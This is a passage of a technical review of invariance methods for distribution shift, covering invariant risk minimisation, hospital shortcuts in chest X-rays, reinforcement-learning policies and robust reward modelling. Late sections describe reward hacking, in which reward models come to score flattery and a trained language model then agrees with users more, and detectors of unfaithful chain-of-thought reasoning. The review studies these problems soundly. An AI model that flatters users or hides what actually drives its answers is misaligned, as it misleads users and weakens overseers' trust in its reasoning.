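Once developers have a set of features F(X) that seem to have a stable relation with Y, they can use them to sort new shifts. The sorting follows from the earlier identity for the change in risk, with F in place of X. For a model that uses only F, there are three possibilities:

- **Only the rest of X moved.** P(F) and P(Y|F) are both unchanged, so the model's risk is exactly the same. The shift is irrelevant, however large it looks in the raw inputs.
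- **P(F) moved but P(Y|F) did not.** This is covariate shift in features that matter, so it may or may not do harm.
- **P(Y|F) moved.** The invariance has failed, at least for this environment.

A developer can first run a two-sample test on F(X), which requires no labels. If P(F) has changed, the developer can estimate the new risk using importance weights calculated from F. Finally, whether or not P(F) has changed, the developer needs to label a random sample of target cases to check whether Y still has the same relation to F.

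The sorting applies only to models that use F and nothing else. The next table compares two models from the X₁ and X₂ example, both fitted where s is 10.

| What changes | Result of sorting, with F = X₁ | Error of model using X₁ | Error of model using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 10 | 0.91 |
| X₂ reads 10 units too high | Only the rest of X moved | 10 | 83.6 |
| The variance of X₁ doubles | P(F) moved | 10 | 0.91 |
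| The effect of X₁ on Y halves | P(Y\|F) moved | 12.5 | 0.93 |
| The variance of the noise in Y doubles | P(Y\|F) moved | 20 | 0.99 |

The one shift classed as irrelevant greatly increases the error of the model that also uses X₂. The two failures of invariance barely affect that model, because X₂ depends on Y however Y is determined. The last row also shows a limit of invariant risk minimisation. Its constraint concerns the best prediction for each input, which is still X₁ when the noise doubles, so a model can satisfy the constraint while its error doubles.

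Separating relevant from irrelevant shifts can also reduce false alarms in anomaly detection, where a detector trains only on normal examples and flags anything unusual. In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a bank fraud detector trained mostly on transactions from business hours. It might flag honest customers who are active at night and miss a fraud at noon. The researchers divide the input into features that determine whether an example is an anomaly and "style" features that vary with the environment. During training, they penalize differences in how the detector represents normal examples from different environments, and they measure these differences with maximum mean discrepancy.

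Adding the penalty to six existing detectors raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 2 to 8 percentage points on tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data, and by 5 to 15 points on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example.

The penalty makes P(F) the same across environments for normal examples, which is a different requirement from a stable P(Y|F). This suits differences in slide staining, but if the healthy tissue itself differs between hospitals, the penalty could remove information the detector needs. Carvalho and colleagues also found that too large a penalty worsened performance, and they suggest that it could make the representations uninformative.

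*Beyond Invariance* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that combine several types of data. The method measures how much each factor in the data shifts and how much intervening on that factor affects the prediction, then uses both measurements to decide which factors to suppress or keep.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Most deployed models also use unstable features, so changes in details irrelevant to the task can still make them perform worse. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana.

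A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network therefore did no worse at Indiana than within either hospital system, and the main problem was that the combined test had greatly overstated its ability.

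A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Half of each set came from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and the overall pneumonia rate in each was 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

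| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training set, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals. All four unbalanced training sets led to worse results at Indiana than the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the improvement at the training hospitals clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

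The same thing could happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency scans, and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. If they exchanged scanners, the patients' lungs would look the same to a doctor, but a network that had learned to associate the scanner with pneumonia would change its predictions.

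Treating each hospital as an environment and searching for a stable P(Y|F) would not solve this problem on its own, because the hospitals also differ by label shift, meaning that their pneumonia rates differ. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at both hospitals. By Bayes' theorem, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate and an 11% chance at NIH's rate, so the shadow would fail the test even if it were a genuine sign of the disease. Sampling the training data so that every hospital has the same pneumonia rate, as in the middle row of the table, removes this difference.

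### What a causal graph adds

Developers who know how their data arise can sometimes identify stable features without comparing environments. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) represents the variables as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the arrows that may change after deployment. A prediction is stable if it does not rely on any path through a marked arrow. The paper describes three increasingly precise ways to make predictions stable.

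The simplest invariance method is to choose which recorded variables the model uses, as invariant causal prediction does. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. If the records show who received intensive care, a model that includes this variable does not depend on the admission policy. But sometimes no recorded variable is safe to use. For example, the hospital department may affect both the style of an X-ray and the chance that the patient has pneumonia. If nobody recorded the department and its preferred style may change, the only stable option is to ignore the X-ray and predict the average rate of pneumonia for everyone.

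A more precise approach is to calculate what the prediction would be if someone had set a variable from outside, so that its value gave no information about its usual causes. Suppose that 10% of all patients have pneumonia, that X-rays in one style come from a department where 30% of patients have it, and that a certain shadow is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. An ordinary model would give a patient with that style and shadow a 72% chance of pneumonia. If the style gave no information about the department, the chance would be 40%. The 40% figure still uses the shadow, but it doesn't change when other departments adopt the style.

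The most precise approach removes a single arrow by calculating what a variable would have been if one of its causes had taken a reference value. In a linear model, this means subtracting that cause's contribution. This approach preserves the most information but requires the strongest assumptions about how the variables affect one another, and the training data may not be enough to calculate the result.

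All these approaches assume that the important variables are recorded. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) consider cases in which developers see only imperfect stand-ins for the causes and effects of Y. A patient's answer to "do you smoke?", for instance, does not record how much the person smokes. If smokers at one hospital smoke more heavily, a "yes" there goes with a higher risk. No set of such features is perfectly invariant. Mazaheri and colleagues therefore measure how much information the environment still provides about Y once the features are known, and look for features that keep this amount small. In their model, a stand-in for a cause usually helps, even though its own relation to Y is unstable, while a stand-in for a shifting effect makes the problem worse.

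#### Stability against average performance

Leaving out unstable features protects against large shifts but usually lowers accuracy when shifts are small. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated environments in which one causal effect varied around its training value of 5. When the effect's standard deviation was below about 3.1, a model that used the unstable information performed better on average than one that left it out, but its worst-case error was higher at every level of variation they tried.

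They found the same trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals. They trained each model on one season and used it to predict the square root of hourly rentals in the other three. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, while the other model also used the actual temperature and how warm it felt.

| Mean squared error | Stable model | Model with all four features |
|---|---|---|
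| Training season, median | 41 | 37 |
| Other seasons, average | 58 | 51 |
| Other seasons, highest minus lowest | 35 | 105 |

The stable model was more predictable but had a higher average error, even in new seasons. Subbaswamy and colleagues chose its features using data from all four seasons, an advantage it would not have in a real deployment. A rental company that wants the lowest average error should probably keep the temperature features. For a medical system with a strict limit on its error in any one hospital, a stable model could be the better choice despite its higher average error.

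## When invariance methods succeed and fail

Invariant risk minimisation became known through an experiment on Colored MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. Researchers later investigated whether the method's success depended on the task's design.

### Colored MNIST

The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image correctly, flipped 25% of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour predicts it with 85% accuracy on average in training and 10% in the test.

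| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour. It probably also memorised some of the random labels, because no rule based on colour and digit can exceed 85% accuracy in training. Invariant risk minimisation lowered training accuracy by 17 points but raised test accuracy by 50 points, to within about six points of a network trained without the colours.

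However, the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings. They tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. A developer who has not yet seen the target environment cannot do this. Kamath and colleagues repeated the task with a squared loss and 100 random choices of settings. The invariant networks usually did much better in the test environment than the ordinary ones, but the network that scored best on the training objective did worse there than a model that always outputs zero. The experiment shows that the method can find a stable predictor, but it does not show that a developer would know which trained network to use.

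### How many environments the method needs

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST because it had only one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied what happens with more spurious features. In their model, each input mixes stable and spurious features, and the average of each spurious feature within a class varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from every environment, so any failure comes from the method, not from small samples.

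When the mixture is linear, invariant risk minimisation finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if there are more environments than spurious features, apart from some degenerate cases. With fewer environments, or an equal number, it generally selects a predictor that relies on spurious features.

Suppose, for example, that all features have a standard deviation of 1, and that one stable feature averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. Two spurious features average 2 and 1 for sick patients in the first hospital, and 1 and 2 in the second. For healthy patients, the signs are reversed. Each spurious feature is related to the illness differently in the two hospitals, but their sum averages 3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones in both, so the sum looks perfectly stable.

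A classifier that uses the stable feature and this sum is 99% accurate in both hospitals, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so the method selects it. In a new hospital where both spurious features change sign, the classifier's accuracy is 7%. Training data from a third hospital where both features averaged 2 would have shown that the sum is unstable.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a condition of this kind for linear models. It requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent directions that the learned representation keeps. For 1,000 input dimensions and r = 10, that is more than 1,090 environments. They called the condition pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues require far fewer environments because they don't count input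 dimensions that carry no separate information. But 20 spurious features would still require 21 hospitals, and the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues had only three hospital systems.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 spurious features, the region where it ignores them can contain all but about four in a million training inputs, so the penalty for instability is close to zero. If the average of every spurious feature moves 1.5 standard deviations away from the averages in training, more than 99.9% of new inputs fall outside the region, and the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the spurious features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong on about 97% of inputs.

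This proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee stability far from the training environments, but not that training would find such a contrived predictor. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor behave differently on the training data than elsewhere.

### What the practical penalty measures

The full definition of invariance requires the same best prediction in every environment, but the practical penalty only checks whether rescaling the model's outputs would reduce the error.

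Kamath and colleagues show that the difference can matter even in a version of Colored MNIST with only two binary inputs. The label is 1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives outputs for images whose digit indicates a label of 1.

| | Colour agrees with digit | Colour disagrees |
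|---|---|---|
| Best output in the first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Best output in the second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Rule chosen under the practical constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Rule that uses only the digit | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A rule that uses colour is not invariant under the full definition, because the best outputs differ between the environments. But the outputs of the rule in the third row are slightly too high when the colour agrees and too low when it disagrees. These errors cancel when the only permitted correction is to rescale all the outputs together, so the penalty is zero. The method selects this rule because it also has a lower training error than the digit-only rule.

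When the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, this rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the digit-only rule. All three rules still predict the same labels, so their accuracy stays at 90%, and their losses differ only because they make those predictions with different confidence.

Adding more environments of the same kind would not help. The rescaling condition reduces to the same two equations for any colour error rate, and the rule in the third row satisfies both. Kamath and colleagues found that the method still returns that rule however many environments they add, as long as the colour's error rate stays below 28% in each.

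The theory had predicted that invariant neural networks would do worse than ordinary ones, but in experiments on the corresponding images they did about as badly. When the network processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the theory, the invariant method's disadvantage became clearer.

Sampling noise is another difficulty. In another example, three environments identify the digit-only rule exactly. But if their error rates change by half a percentage point or less, as they might in a finite sample, "always output zero" becomes the only rule that meets the constraint exactly. A developer therefore has to use a moderate penalty, and there is no established way to choose its strength from the training data.

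### How the strength of the penalty matters

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, try to predict what happens as the penalty grows. They borrow from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms. Near the transition the magnetisation is small, so the first few terms of a series are enough to describe it. The weight a model gives to a spurious feature is also small when an invariance method is working, so the same approximation applies.

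In their simplest model, the weight on a feature is the product of two trained numbers, as in a small two-layer network. Let a be the strength of the feature's relation to the output, γ its sensitivity to the environment, μ the strength of the usual penalty on large parameters, and m the curvature of the loss. After training, the size of the weight is

max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of penalties that are quadratic and quartic (fourth-order) in the trained numbers. The quadratic penalty can bring the weight to exactly zero, while the quartic penalty only shrinks it by dividing it by a larger number.

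Suppose m = 1 and μ = 0.1. A spurious feature has a = 0.6 and γ = 1, and a stable feature has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

| Penalty | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic, strength 5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic, strength 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Quartic, strength 5 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Quartic, strength 25 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A quadratic penalty between 3.5 and 24 removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. Outside this range, the model keeps both features or loses both. Methods that match average features across environments behave like the quadratic penalty.

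Invariant risk minimisation starts out like the quartic penalty, but its higher-order terms can make the effect uneven, with sudden drops when the penalty is strong. This fits Kamath and colleagues' two-input example, where a stronger penalty made the model rely more on colour.

Experiments on small networks, including one with MNIST images, showed most of the predicted patterns, although the penalty strengths at which the changes occurred varied with the network. The stable features also disappeared at weaker penalties when samples were smaller. Penalties that did little harm with 8,192 examples per environment damaged these features with 256. The most successful penalties used the true sensitivity of each feature, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of training environments cannot determine these sensitivities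 without further assumptions. The theory explains why tuning is delicate, but a developer would still have to estimate γ.

### Results on benchmarks

Tuning was also central to DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). As Kamath and colleagues summarise the result, ordinary training with current models and data augmentation matched the best specialised methods. Wang and colleagues stress another lesson, that the rankings of methods depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings. The problem these methods were meant to solve was real. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues documented large losses of performance in WILDS, their 2021 collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts.

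Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested a possible reason in their original paper. When people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between image and label is nearly the same everywhere. A flexible enough model can then be almost perfect in every environment, and ordinary training on varied data will bring it closer to that. Colored MNIST makes such accuracy impossible by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. On this account, invariance should help more when the label comes from outside the image, such as when a biopsy provides the label for an X-ray.

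This is plausible for photographs, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, the relation between inputs and outputs often did change, yet methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary ones.

Another explanation is that the benchmarks contain too few environments. To support this view, Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, cites a lower bound on the error from a 2024 paper by Yimu Wang and colleagues. The bound assumes unlimited data within each environment, and Zheng asks what can be guaranteed with little data.

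Zheng's answer concerns ordinary training with a penalty on complex models, not an invariance method. The bound on how much error increases from the training sample to the target has one term for limited data and another for the distance between source and target. The distance term can be large. For a loss between 0 and 1, an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1, out of a maximum of 0.83, adds 28 percentage points to the bound. Zheng accepts that nothing in the training data can reduce this term.

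The first part of the bound is too small to be correct, so the paper does not establish the guarantee it claims. For example, suppose a fixed model is wrong at random half the time and is tested in ten environments with 100 cases each. The theorem measures stability by how much replacing one environment can change the average error, which here is at most 10 percentage points. It then gives at most a 5% chance that the measured error exceeds the true error by 0.4 points, but ordinary sampling variation produces such a difference about 40% of the time. The mistake seems to come from a step in the proof that rescales the permitted deviation but not the quantity that deviates.

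### The invariance principle in other kinds of training

Researchers have carried the idea behind invariant risk minimisation over to other training objectives, where its meaning can change.

One such objective, maximal coding rate reduction, trains a network to place examples of the same class close together and different classes in separate directions. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds had the usual background for their class. When the backgrounds were swapped, the model recognised 57% of landbirds and 11% of waterbirds.

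Zhou and colleagues then added a requirement, modelled on invariant risk minimisation, that the same linear transformation of the features must be best for the objective in every environment. They proved that this does not rule out the failure. Suppose the background matches the bird in 99% of training images and 1% of test images. The error of a classifier based on the background rises from 1% to 99%. Yet the objective has the same value and the same transformations are still best, because the two classes are as well separated as before and the objective does not depend on which class is on which side.

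The failure does not apply to invariant risk minimisation as Arjovsky and colleagues defined it. If the background's reliability varied between training environments, the best prediction from the background would vary too, so the full definition would rule out relying on it. The result is also limited because, when every kind of test image can occur in training, a perfect optimum of the objective in the model does use the stable feature. The solutions that fail are only close to optimal, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether training would end at one of them.

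Detectors of unfaithful reasoning provide a more practical test. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is unfaithful if something else produced the answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied whether detectors give the same result when the text changes in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrase or translation. Their own detector, also called SIFT, uses the model's internal activations. They trained it with the penalty from invariant risk minimisation and with DANN, which makes features look alike across environments.

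On 14,996 pieces of reasoning, SIFT changed its verdict 64% less often than the best single alternative. But Mohammad and colleagues also measured how often verdicts changed when only the random seed was different, and found that seeds accounted for more than 80% of the instability. Before the experiment, they had predicted that shifts would alter more than 25% of verdicts. Shifts altered only 5.0% of verdicts for an older detector and 7.4% for SIFT. By this measure, SIFT was slightly less stable under shift, which is what invariance training is supposed to improve, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement.

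Combining several runs of a detector gave nearly the same benefit as SIFT. On a score that rewards both stability and sensitivity to real changes, SIFT reached 0.72, an ensemble of four seeds 0.71 and the best single detector 0.67. When SIFT and an ensemble each gave verdicts on 70% of the cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that chance could explain. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51% of cases when it had to meet a guaranteed limit on errors. Tests of an invariance method should compare it with an ensemble of ordinary models, because a comparison with a single ordinary model overstates the gain.

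### Better environments, stronger assumptions and matched pairs

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that many failures come from poorly chosen environments. Arjovsky and colleagues say environments have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset are useless because they have the same distribution, and splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation the method is meant to find.

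Kamath and colleagues provide some theoretical support by showing that, if there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities vary smoothly enough with some underlying condition, almost any two different environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. This is compatible with the count of Rosenfeld and colleagues because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, which makes a coincidence like the stable-looking sum in the two hospitals unlikely. With continuous features, a developer can always find some weighted combination that happens to match in two environments.

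The positive result also applies only to the full definition of invariance. The practical penalty can fail with any number of environments. Evidence from practice is modest. Mohammad and colleagues found that training on reasoning from three or four language models reduced the loss in AUC on an unfamiliar model from 0.18 to 0.14, and that the invariance penalty contributed more to this improvement than the other parts of their method. More varied environments are worth collecting, but a developer cannot tell from the training data when there are enough.

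Another response is to make stronger assumptions. Kamath and colleagues describe a case in which two features both have a stable relation to the label, but one is more informative in training and less informative later. Invariant risk minimisation wrongly picks that one. Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to be the same in every environment would prevent this mistake, but that requirement cannot be met whenever class frequencies differ between environments, as the frequency of pneumonia did between hospitals.

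Zhou and colleagues offer a weaker condition. If class frequencies stay the same and the distribution of features within each class moves by at most 5 points in total variation distance, the error rate of any classifier built on those features changes by at most 5 points. The guarantee is sound, but the developer has to assume that the features will remain stable in the target, and that stability is most of what the method was meant to achieve.

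Matched pairs are the most convincing reply because they add information that the environments lack. A pair consists of two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. Bai, Currie and colleagues, in *GRIT* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), use such pairs in four steps:

1. Run both members of each pair through a fixed, pretrained network and subtract one set of features from the other.
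2. Find the directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every training example.
4. Train any classifier on what remains.

If swapping the background changes one feature by about 3 units and the others by about 0.1, the method removes the first and keeps the others. An older approach penalises the classifier whenever the two members of a pair get different scores. This discourages it from using any feature that differs at all, including useful ones that differ only because the pairs are imperfect.

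Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the target error. One part comes from estimating the wrong directions, and with enough pairs it shrinks with the inverse square root of their number. This part also depends on the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest irrelevant change they contain. For example, a thousand pairs with new backgrounds and two with new lighting would give a poor estimate of the effect of lighting. They assume that some linear part of the pretrained features has a stable relation to the label, and the bound has a separate term for covariate shift in that part.

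Bai and colleagues tested eight training methods, including ordinary training, on versions of Colored MNIST and the bird photographs. Removing the directions raised average accuracy under shift for all eight methods and beat the older penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. The gains for ordinary training show that the pairs help even without a special invariance objective.

Pairs protect only against the kinds of change they contain. In photographs of cars where both the background and a nearby object were misleading, Bai and colleagues got the best accuracy on the group where the model did worst by combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied the object. Using either kind alone gave lower accuracy. To collect such pairs, a developer must suspect in advance that the background or the object might mislead the model, and be sure that changing it leaves the correct label the same.

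## Invariance applied to policies and reward models

An agent can ignore anything in its environment that doesn't affect its rewards, just as a good bird classifier can ignore the background of a photograph. But deciding what to ignore is harder for an agent, because a variable that doesn't affect the reward now may affect it several steps later.

### What an agent can safely ignore

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, use CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, to show why an agent needs to know more than the causes of its immediate reward. The reward at each step depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Suppose these are the same in two states, but the pole is falling in one and swinging back up in the other. Both states earn the same reward, so a method that looked only for causes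 of the immediate reward would discard the pole's speed. The agent needs the speed because it determines the angle at the next step.

The agent should therefore keep the variables that affect the reward directly, the variables that affect those variables at the next step, and so on. If it ignores everything else, the states fall into groups. Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group if, for every action a and every group G,

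R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

Here R is the expected reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group G. For a dishwashing robot, two kitchens with the same dirty plates but different wallpaper meet both conditions. If a policy depends only on the group, new wallpaper cannot change its return, so the shift is irrelevant for that policy.

To find the right variables, Zhang and colleagues assume that all environments share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in what the agent observes. They then apply the invariant causal prediction of Peters and colleagues repeatedly:

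1. Find the direct causes of the reward by looking for a relation that is stable across environments.
2. For each variable found, find the direct causes of its next value in the same way.
3. Continue until no new variables appear.

The procedure keeps the original method's guarantee against false causes, but it also becomes impractical with many variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to keep the features that predict rewards and future states. They train a second network to predict from these features which environment an image came from, and they train the first to prevent the second from succeeding.

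When trained on two background colours, this method predicted a simulated running robot's movements against new backgrounds better than training on pooled data did. Invariant risk minimisation did worse and was very difficult to tune. In another task, the agent received a noisy version of the true state and a noiseless copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The copy was easier to learn from, but the method lost much less performance in the test than either alternative. Its errors still grew with new camera angles, but more slowly than those of the other methods.

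Small errors matter more for an agent than for a classifier because they accumulate. If the reward predicted from the learned features is off by 0.01 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the predicted return can be off by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

### The coloured keys

A policy can also learn what to ignore without a model of the environment. In *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020), a robot on a small grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys are red or green in training and grey in the test.

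Their method gives each training environment its own policy, and the robot acts on the average of these policies. Training updates the policies in turn, changing each one to raise the average's return in that policy's environment. It aims for a point where changing any one policy alone can't raise that return further. Under some technical conditions, the average is then the best policy in every training environment at once.

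The table compares this method with PPO, which it builds on. Each number is the average reward over ten training runs, and the results for the grey keys also include the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Red keys | Green keys | Grey keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| Invariant policy optimisation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The difference of 0.05 on grey keys is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance. The smaller variation between runs is clearer evidence of an improvement. But a policy that completely ignored colour would have scored about 0.94 on grey keys too. The reward is 1 − 0.9t/250 for reaching the goal in t steps, so 0.94 corresponds to about 17 steps. If the robot always either reached the goal in about 17 steps or failed, PPO failed on about 15% of the grey-key levels and the invariant method on about 10%.

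In a control task with 1,000 distracting measurements, the invariant method's control cost fell from 79 with two training environments to 43 with ten, while the cost for ordinary training fell from 98 to 69. A controller that saw the true state had a cost of 32. But with only 100 distracting measurements, adding an extra layer to an ordinary policy worked better than the invariant method.

The method requires that the training environments differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. Key colour meets this condition because any key opens the door. If a level had two keys and only the one matching the door's colour worked, a robot that ignored colour would often choose the wrong one. The irrelevant feature also has to vary during training, and in CoinRun the coin's position did not.

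Sometimes developers have no rewards, only records of what an expert did. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) looks for the features that cause the expert's actions in every environment. In driving, for example, these would include the road and other cars but not the scenery. They report that the method generalised well to new environments in control and healthcare tasks, and that adding the penalty from invariant risk minimisation to existing imitation methods was generally not enough. The method assumes that the data include everything that influenced the expert. Since the expert's behaviour defines what is relevant, the features behind a bad habit would also count as relevant if the expert had that habit in every environment.

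### How reward models learn the wrong features

A reward model can give high scores for length, formatting or flattery if the answers people preferred in its training data tended to have these features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the case of flattery, in which the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and a language model trained on those scores then agrees with users even more.

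Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question. If the model gives the answers scores s₁ and s₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

σ(s₁ − s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

A reward difference of 2 between two answers corresponds to an 88% probability that people choose the higher-scoring one. Training raises the predicted probability of the answer people chose, regardless of which features distinguish it from the other. If the chosen answer was both more accurate and longer, the pair provides no evidence for rewarding accuracy rather than length.

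### Crome: pairs with a known difference

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add artificial pairs that separate these explanations. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. Ask a language model which qualities should count for a given question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
2. Have it rewrite a good answer to make one of these qualities worse, or a poor answer to make one better, while changing as little else as possible. Train the reward model to prefer the better version.
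3. Take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. Train the reward model to call this pair a tie.
4. Keep mainly the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. Train on these and the original pairs together.

For example, two answers about global warming, one with bullet points and one without, might appear under a question about boiling eggs. Neither is any use, so their formatting should not make one better than the other. The loss for a tie is −½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The formula for the combined loss in the paper has the wrong sign for this term, which would reward large differences.)

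The next table shows how often three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B picked the better answer. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data. The last row comes from reWordBench, which changes the test inputs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrases, extra quotation marks or irrelevant code.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the same source as the training data | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
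| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome's advantage appears only on new data. Part of it comes from Crome's higher accuracy before the superficial changes, not from robustness to them. With the changes, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%. These figures are for models that compare two answers side by side. For models that score each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM was about half as large on reWordBench and smaller still on RewardBench.

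The quality of the artificial pairs also matters. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write them. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method is responsible for Crome's strength, but the size of the fall suggests that much of the benefit came from using the stronger model.

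There is also a gap in what the ties teach. Suppose a reward model calculates

score = relevance × (accuracy + bonus for bullet points)

When the question is unrelated, relevance is zero and every pair is a tie, as required. But bullet points still earn a bonus in every relevant answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested an alternative that targets this bonus directly by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, keeping the worse answer's style, and labeling the pair a tie. This version had the highest accuracy on reWordBench, although the rewritten answers did not always match the content exactly.

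### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model's structure and leave the training pairs as they are. A language model first turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers. Their method, CausalRM, then works as follows:

1. An encoder splits this information into a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512.
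2. The reward depends only on the causal part.
3. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
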